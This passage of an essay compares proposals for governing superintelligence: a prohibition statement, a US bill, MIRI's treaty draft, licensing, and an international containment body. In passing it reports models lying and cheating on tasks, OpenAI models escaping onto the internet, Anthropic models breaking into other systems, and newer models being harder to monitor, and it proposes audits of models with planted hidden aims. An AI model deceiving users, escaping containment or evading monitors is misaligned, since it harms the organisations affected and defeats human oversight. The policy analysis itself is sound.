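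Supporters described the statement differently. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, it is close to what he told the Senate in 2023, when he wanted companies to demonstrate safety before selling anything.

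The public support condition goes further than any ordinary licence requirement, since a drug company does not have to show that the public wants its drug. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge either condition or how an official would recognise a training run heading for superintelligence.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a much harsher law on 23 September 2026. According to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the law would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). The statement the scientists signed set conditions for lifting its prohibition, so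 their signatures don't commit them to a permanent one.

The most thorough argument that licences and lawsuits are too weak comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a fair summary of their prediction for superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Their colleagues at the institute then drafted a treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reason roughly as follows:

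- Engineers do not write an AI system's goals. They train it, and nobody can reliably read from the result what it will do in a new situation.
- Today's models still sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks, although their developers try to prevent it.
- Harder problems will probably appear only in systems capable enough to overpower people, and by then people could not correct them.

Engineers, courts and legislators normally learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, the families win compensation and the regulator changes the rules. None of this could happen if the first serious failure of a superintelligent system killed everyone. Nobody would be left to sue, and a licensing agency would have to be right the first time. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align such systems with human values, "including regulators".

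The threat of damages would also give the developer little extra reason to be careful, because its executives would die in the disaster too. Scher and colleagues think companies keep racing anyway because each expects the others to continue if it stops, so they want a treaty, led by the United States and China, that binds everyone at once.

Their draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, runs in that range would cost about $7,000 to $700,000, so many university laboratories would need permission for their experiments. These restrictions would go far beyond what Fei-Fei Li had feared from SB 1047.

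Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. At the speed Clark assumed, 16 chips would reach the lower limit in about nine days and the upper one in about two and a half years. People could keep using existing AI, but governments would restrict research on better training methods, because better methods could make small training runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up real benefits and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

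### A licensing agency can say no

The treaty's middle tier is itself a licensing system, since developers would need approval for runs in that tier. Licensing can also have much the same effect as a ban. If developers bear the burden of proof and none can meet it, the agency must refuse every application. For superintelligence, the licence would have to cover training as well as release.

A ban's advantage is that it gives officials fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agency receives ten applications a year for systems that would be catastrophic, and wrongly approves 2% of them. The chance of at least one wrong approval within five years is

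1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A regulator that let through one bad medicine in fifty could recall it, and the public would probably tolerate that error rate. The same rate is far too high if a single mistake is irreversible. A ban doesn't entirely remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which systems it covers. An official could wrongly conclude that a planned model falls short of superintelligence and allow it to be built.

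The argument for prohibition depends heavily on whether the first failure would be irreversible, which the failures of 2026 were not. OpenAI's escaped models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, and Anthropic later found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The damage seems to have been limited, which supports people who expect smaller accidents to give a warning. But the companies were slow to notice, and a more capable system could do much more damage in several days. MIRI's argument is about systems that could overpower humanity, so failures by weaker ones can't settle it.

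### An international body for containment

Those failures prompted the letter of 13 October 2026. More than 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that stop a model from reaching systems it should not. The body would also keep a record of failures and eventually publish it. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement.

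In the short term, without waiting for the new body, the scientists wanted developers to use computers with no internet connection when testing models capable of cyberattacks, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Effective isolation would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It is less useful after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

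The letter asks for much less than a ban and addresses a problem that has already occurred. Yann LeCun did not sign it, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. But anyone who believes that has a good reason to want engineering standards. Of the five texts, this one depends least on whether superintelligence could kill everyone.

The proposed register would record failures rather than models. Nichols (2026) explains in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signatories wanted developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure. SB 53's reporting rule is much narrower.

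An international body would also need some way to make companies comply. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards, a proposal described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A company that wanted European customers would have a commercial reason to comply even if its own government did not require it. This would not stop a government that wanted a powerful model for its own use.

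Support for international rules extends into AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees and executives asked for a framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release.

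### What evidence should change their minds?

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can show that a model is safe before releasing it. Certification and licensing both depend on developers being able to show this well enough for outsiders to judge. Scher and colleagues think nobody can show it for superintelligence.

Researchers could test part of this by planting hidden aims in some models and asking independent auditors to find them without knowing which models were altered. If auditors caught nearly all of them, and kept doing so as models became more capable, supporters of prohibition should become more willing to accept licensing. If models that passed audits kept doing things their safety cases had ruled out, supporters of licensing should become more willing to accept prohibition.

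The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are harder to monitor, which is some evidence for prohibition. The first report of a United Nations scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs is weaker evidence. According to Rudaw, it found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, but a guarantee is a very demanding standard, which aircraft don't meet either.

The argument for liability assumes that courts can act in time, or that the fear of lawsuits will change companies' behaviour before courts act. The lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach is a modest test of this. If the judge dismisses it without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, and similar breaches continue, supporters of liability should rely less on lawsuits. Sceptics should reconsider if developers tighten their testing because their lawyers or insurers insist on it. No lawsuit can show that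 courts would cope with a disaster that left nobody able to sue, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs another remedy too.

Whether national law is enough depends on how quickly other countries catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If dangerous abilities reach developers the law doesn't cover that quickly, the law provides little time to prepare defences. National licensing would be much more valuable if the lag were several years.

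National law can do more about containment failures, because the leading companies are mostly American, but the victims may be elsewhere. The Canadian Press reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. She would have good reason to change her mind if there were a serious breach that the act gave the Commission no power to prevent or punish.

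The scientists also differ, perhaps most of all, in how much they allow for what is politically possible. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig backed SB 1047 as a minimum and then backed SB 813 with Hadfield, apparently because each bill might pass. Scher and colleagues designed what they thought was necessary and admitted that the political will for it did not exist. The pragmatic approach also has risks, since even SB 813's voluntary scheme lost its main incentive on the way to becoming law.

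Prohibitionists can take some encouragement from a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the institute campaigns for that position, and the earlier polls on SB 1047 showed how much wording affects results. Serious talks between the United States and China on limits that each could verify would be better evidence that a treaty was attainable. If years pass without such talks, people who want a treaty should put more effort into weaker laws.

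They might reply that weak laws make things worse by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. So far there is some evidence against this. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which did not require audits, and a year later Illinois copied most of that law and added compulsory audits.
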